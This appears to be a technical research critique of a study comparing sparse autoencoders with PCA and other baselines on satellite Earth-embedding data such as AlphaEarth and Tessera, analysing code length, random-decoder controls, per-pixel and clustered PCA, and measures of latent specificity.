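All these methods use about 16 coefficients per pixel, but an SAE's 16 active latents vary by pixel and can be any of 1,024, while fixed PCA always uses the same 16 components. By the code-length formula given earlier, identifying the SAE's active latents takes log₂ C(1024,16), or about 116 bits. The coefficients add 128 bits at 8 bits each, for a total of about 244. Fixed PCA needs just the 128 bits for coefficients, so it could keep 30 components in the same 244 bits. If both methods used 4 bits per coefficient, PCA could match the SAE's code length with 44 components, and at 16 bits it could do so with 23. Storing all 64 numbers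 of the original vector at 8 bits each would take 512 bits.

The SAE also has 132,160 parameters, about 120 times as many as PCA with 16 components. It trained for 50,000 steps with about 77,000 pixels per step, or 3.9 billion pixels including repeats, while PCA used 100,000 pixels. Training the SAE took nearly four million times as much computation as fitting PCA, by the usual estimates.

These differences matter less than they seem to. A covariance matrix for 64 dimensions has only 2,080 distinct entries, so 100,000 pixels, each from a different place, should be enough to estimate it. The SAE also needs little compute in absolute terms, with a median training time of 22 minutes on one graphics card for AlphaEarth. Width isn't the main cause of the SAE's lead either, since increasing it from 512 to 2,048 latents changed the variance explained by less than 0.01. The researchers didn't test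 an SAE with 128 latents, which would have been the closest match to 64 signed components.

### Why most of the baselines add little

ICA's score matches PCA's to within 0.001 because both methods reconstruct the data from the same 16-dimensional space. FastICA, the version of ICA used here, first uses PCA to reduce the data to 16 dimensions, then looks for a better set of axes within that space. Reconstruction with all 16 axes gives the point in the space closest to the original, whichever axes describe the space.

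The researchers computed each NMF code by ordinary least squares, so every NMF reconstruction lies in one fixed 16-dimensional space, shifted by an offset. The same is true when they keep 16 raw dimensions and set the rest to their means. On the data used for fitting, PCA finds the space of this kind with the lowest squared error. So once an SAE has beaten fixed PCA, beating ICA, NMF and raw dimensions adds no further evidence.

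ICA could be a separate test if its components were chosen for each pixel individually. Its directions are meant to give a few large coefficients and many small ones, so dropping the small ones should lose little. The experimenter would fit all 64 components and, because ICA's directions overlap, choose among them with a sparse encoder such as matching pursuit.

The researchers did give PCA this freedom, but reported the result only in an appendix. With it, PCA closes 67% of the gap to the SAE on AlphaEarth, more than in any of Delisle and Tan's nine language models. The abstract reports that trained SAEs leave eight times less variance unexplained, but the comparison is with the frozen decoder. The SAE leaves about 4.4 times less than per-pixel PCA.

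### PCA at equal code length

The researchers plotted fixed PCA with 32 components on a chart but printed no number for it, so readers have to estimate its score at 30 components. The 48 components after the first 16 explain the remaining 30.4% of the variance. PCA orders components by the variance they explain, so the next 14 must explain at least 14/48 of that remainder, which brings the total to at least 78.5%. If each component explained a constant fraction of what the previous one did, the total would be about 90%. PCA would then leave about 10% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for the SAE.

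Per-pixel PCA comes closer to matching the SAE. It needs 49 bits to name 16 of its 64 components and could keep 23 components within the SAE's 244 bits. It explained 0.88 of the variance with 16 components and 0.98 with 32. Interpolating the logarithm of the unexplained share gives about 0.945 with 23 components, compared with 0.973 for the SAE. To match the SAE, per-pixel PCA would need about 29 components, which is 80% more active latents than the SAE but only about 20% more bits.

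The Tessera result is clearer and needs no interpolation. The SAE explained 0.919 of the variance with 244 bits, while PCA explained only 0.86 even with 32 components chosen per pixel, which take about 356 bits. Fixed PCA with 30 components must do worse than per-pixel PCA with 32, so the SAE beats both forms of PCA at equal code length.

The researchers also trained SAEs on three other sets of Earth embeddings and reported results for fixed PCA at higher L0s. The table adds the number of components PCA could keep at the SAE's code length, with 8 bits per coefficient, and the least variance those components could explain, calculated the same way as for AlphaEarth.

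| Embedding | L0 | SAE | PCA at equal L0 | Components at equal code length | PCA then explains at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus-FM, 768 dimensions | 185 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 271 | 0.941 |
| OlmoEarth, 768 dimensions | 185 | 0.870 | 0.785 | 320 | 0.835 |
| MMEarth, 320 dimensions | 84 | 0.809 | 0.697 | 157 | 0.791 |

At equal L0, the SAE leads by 0.02 to 0.11. At equal code length, it can lead by at most 0.01 to 0.035, and PCA may well be ahead. If PCA's unexplained variance kept shrinking at the average rate between the two L0s the researchers reported, PCA would explain about 0.97, 0.92 and 0.87. Its later components probably help less than that, so these numbers are optimistic, but they are high enough to make the winner uncertain. At an L0 of 16 the SAE does better. On OlmoEarth it explained 0.650, while PCA with the 34 components allowed by the same code length could explain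 at most 0.627. (The SAE result comes from a single run.)

The advantage of SAEs in these data therefore depends on sparsity as well as the budget. When few latents are active, the SAE gains more from choosing its directions than PCA would gain from the bits needed to record that choice, but with 185 active latents, those bits could encode so many more PCA components that the advantage may disappear.

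### A stronger baseline for global data

A single global PCA may also be the wrong form of PCA for these vectors. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) ran separate PCAs around 10,000 places in the continental United States. The leading local direction had an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the leading national direction, compared with 0.125 for random directions, so the important directions mostly differ from one place to another.

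PCA explains far more variance on less varied samples. It needed 16 components to explain 70% of the variance in the global sample. In Maine, about 15 components explained 90% of AlphaEarth's variance and 22 explained 95%, according to *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026). In *From Landslide Conditioning Factors to Satellite Embeddings* (2026), 13 components were enough for 90% in Hong Kong and in Nantou County, Taiwan. *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) reports that 32 components explained 98.1% across 12 cities.

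An experimenter could use this by sorting the pixels into clusters and fitting PCA within each one. With 64 clusters, identifying a pixel's cluster takes 6 bits, which leaves room for 29 components in a 244-bit code. The cluster means and directions would take about 123,000 parameters, slightly fewer than the SAE has. Based on the regional results, this baseline could come close to or exceed the SAE's 0.973. The study includes neither this baseline nor k-means alone.

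The SAE may itself work partly like PCA inside clusters. On AlphaEarth, the six Matryoshka latents with the largest squared activations accounted for 40% of the total squared activation. For five of the first six principal components, the latent closest in direction was among these six. But each of the six was active mainly in one part of the world, and the researchers describe the leading latents as effectively splitting the leading components into regional pieces. Comparing the SAE with PCA inside clusters would show how much of the SAE's advantage comes from this splitting.

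### What the frozen decoder isolates

The frozen decoder follows the control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Its directions stay random, but it has the same width and nearly the same L0 as the trained BatchTopK SAE, so its code takes about the same number of bits. The rise on AlphaEarth from 0.775 with the frozen decoder to 0.973 with the trained SAE therefore comes from learning the directions, apart from a small difference in the offset.

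The researchers fixed the frozen decoder's offset at zero, while the other methods could learn or subtract a mean. PCA's published mean squared error of 0.00425 per dimension is 30.4% of the variance, so the variance is 0.0140 per dimension, or 0.895 in total. AlphaEarth vectors have length 1, so the mean vector has a squared length of 1 − 0.895 = 0.105. The frozen decoder has to use some of its 16 latents to represent this mean. Setting its offset to the mean would be fairer, but would probably close only a small part of the gap.

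On AlphaEarth, the frozen decoder beats fixed PCA because it can choose different directions for each pixel. Per-pixel PCA beats the frozen decoder on both embeddings with a shorter code. A frozen decoder can be a weak baseline, and it is weaker still in wider embeddings. On Copernicus-FM, it explained 0.124 of the variance with 16 latents, compared with 0.676 for fixed PCA, because a thousand random directions cover 768 dimensions much more thinly than they cover 64.

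### Formulas, samples and seeds

The researchers used pooled variance explained and left out 1,335 AlphaEarth pixels that had no data. All the AlphaEarth vectors have the same length, so no pixel can dominate the score as a massive activation would.

The appendix describes the test sample once as 199,870 pixels, two from each patch of land, and once as 256 pixels from each of 4,000 patches. The comparison would be less reliable if the SAEs and PCA had been scored on different samples. Dividing a method's squared error by the share of variance it leaves unexplained gives the variance of the sample it was scored on, which should be the same for every method if the samples match. For AlphaEarth, every row gives 0.0140 to within rounding, so any difference between the samples can't have affected the result much.

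The researchers trained each SAE design with k set to 8, 16 and 32, using three seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.007, far smaller than the 0.09 gap between BatchTopK and per-pixel PCA on AlphaEarth. The three SAE designs beat the frozen decoder and all the fixed baselines at every L0. At k = 32 on AlphaEarth, 75% of the Matryoshka SAE's 1,024 latents were never active, so it achieved its lead at that setting with only about 256.

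### Measures that played no part in training

The researchers also claim that SAE latents are more specific than raw dimensions. They tested this with land-cover, soil and landform maps, whose classes they sorted into 20 groups such as water and cropland. They counted a latent as aligned with a group if its activation separated at least one class in the group from other pixels with an AUROC of 0.65 or more, in either direction. On AlphaEarth, the median raw dimension aligned with 12 groups and the median PCA component with 9. Of the Matryoshka latents that separated any class, 88% aligned with at most one group.

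Eighty percent of those latents aligned with no group, and 8% aligned with exactly one. The frozen decoder did equally well, at 89%, and had more aligned latents, 234 compared with 136.

The researchers explain why sparsity alone produces this result. If a latent is active on a share p of a class's pixels and nowhere else, its AUROC is 0.5 + p/2, so reaching 0.65 requires p to be at least 0.3. An average latent is active on 1.6% of all pixels. If a class covers 30% of the land, such a latent can be active on at most about 5% of the class, for an AUROC of 0.53. Any sparse code will therefore align with few groups. The researchers scored PCA with all its components active, so that comparison also does not separate the effect of the choice of directions from the effect of the number of active latents.

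A different count favours PCA. For 153 of the 159 map classes, at least one of PCA's 64 components reached an AUROC of 0.60. The BatchTopK SAE managed this for 140 classes and the frozen decoder for 129, even though each had 1,024 candidates. These are single runs, and allowing a component to detect a class in either direction helps signed components, but the result gives no reason to prefer the SAE for detecting mapped classes with one latent.

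Two other scores do separate trained SAEs from frozen ones. They measure whether the places where a latent is strongly active look alike or lie close together. For visual similarity on AlphaEarth, the frozen decoder achieved 83–87% of the trained SAEs' improvement over a latent that is equally active everywhere. PCA showed almost no improvement, but the formula puts it at a disadvantage by rescaling each component to run from 0 to 1, which gives most pixels a substantial activation. Splitting each component by sign and removing small coefficients would be a fairer test.

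The researchers also used the codes to predict where a canopy-height model would make large errors in unfamiliar regions. In 77 of 88 tests on AlphaEarth, distances between SAE codes ranked the errors better than distances between the original vectors. Distances between untrained random codes did so in 75, so learning the dictionary made little difference there. On Tessera, however, the random code improved the ranking for canopy height only about a third as much as the SAE did. For elevation on AlphaEarth, the SAE codes ranked errors better than the original vectors in only 41 tests.

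Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, used a measure further removed from reconstruction. They selected SAE latents that became active after some known fires, forest clearings and other disturbances, then tested whether they could use the same latents to date other events. With the selected latents, they placed 85% of the held-out disturbances in the expected period, and they did better in every setting than with random sets of latents from the same dictionary. This shows that the selection found relevant latents, but not that the dictionary had to be learned, because the random sets also came from the trained SAE. Applying the same selection to a frozen decoder and to PCA components would test whether learning was necessary.

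None of these measures tests whether the reconstructions keep the information that users need. An equivalent of patched loss would be to train a classifier on the original vectors, then run it on the reconstructions from the SAE and from PCA. Variance explained is an imperfect substitute for this test. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, accuracy at recognising cropland rose from 90.2% with two principal components to 92.3% with all 64, and the last components still improved accuracy although they held almost no variance.

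### The completed table

The table covers AlphaEarth at an L0 of about 16. The parameter counts, compute and code lengths are estimates made with the methods used earlier, and the PCA scores at 244 bits come from the estimates above.

| | BatchTopK SAE | Frozen decoder | Fixed PCA | Per-pixel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.973 | 0.775 | 0.696 | 0.88 |
| Active latents per pixel | 16.1 | 16.3 | 16 | 16 |
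| Dictionary width | 1,024 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |
| Bits to identify latents | 116 | 116 | 0 | 49 |
| Code length, 8-bit coefficients | 244 | 244 | 128 | 177 |
| Variance explained at about 244 bits | 0.973 | 0.775 | About 0.90 (30 components) | About 0.945 (23 components) |
| Parameters | 132,160 | 132,096, half of them random | 1,088 | 4,160 |
| Training pixels, with repeats | 3.9 billion | 3.9 billion | 100,000 | 100,000 |
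| Training FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Training runs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Map classes detected, of 159 | 140 | 129 | 153, using all 64 components | Not tested |

A conclusion that stays within this evidence would read:

On AlphaEarth and Tessera embeddings, a BatchTopK SAE with 1,024 latents explains more variance than PCA when both use about 16 coefficients per pixel, even when PCA can use different components for each pixel. At equal code length, the SAE still explains more variance on Tessera and probably explains about three percentage points more on AlphaEarth. Learned directions reconstruct these embeddings much better than random directions. Most of the apparent specificity of single latents comes from sparsity, and the SAE did not detect more mapped classes than PCA. PCA fitted within clusters remains untested.
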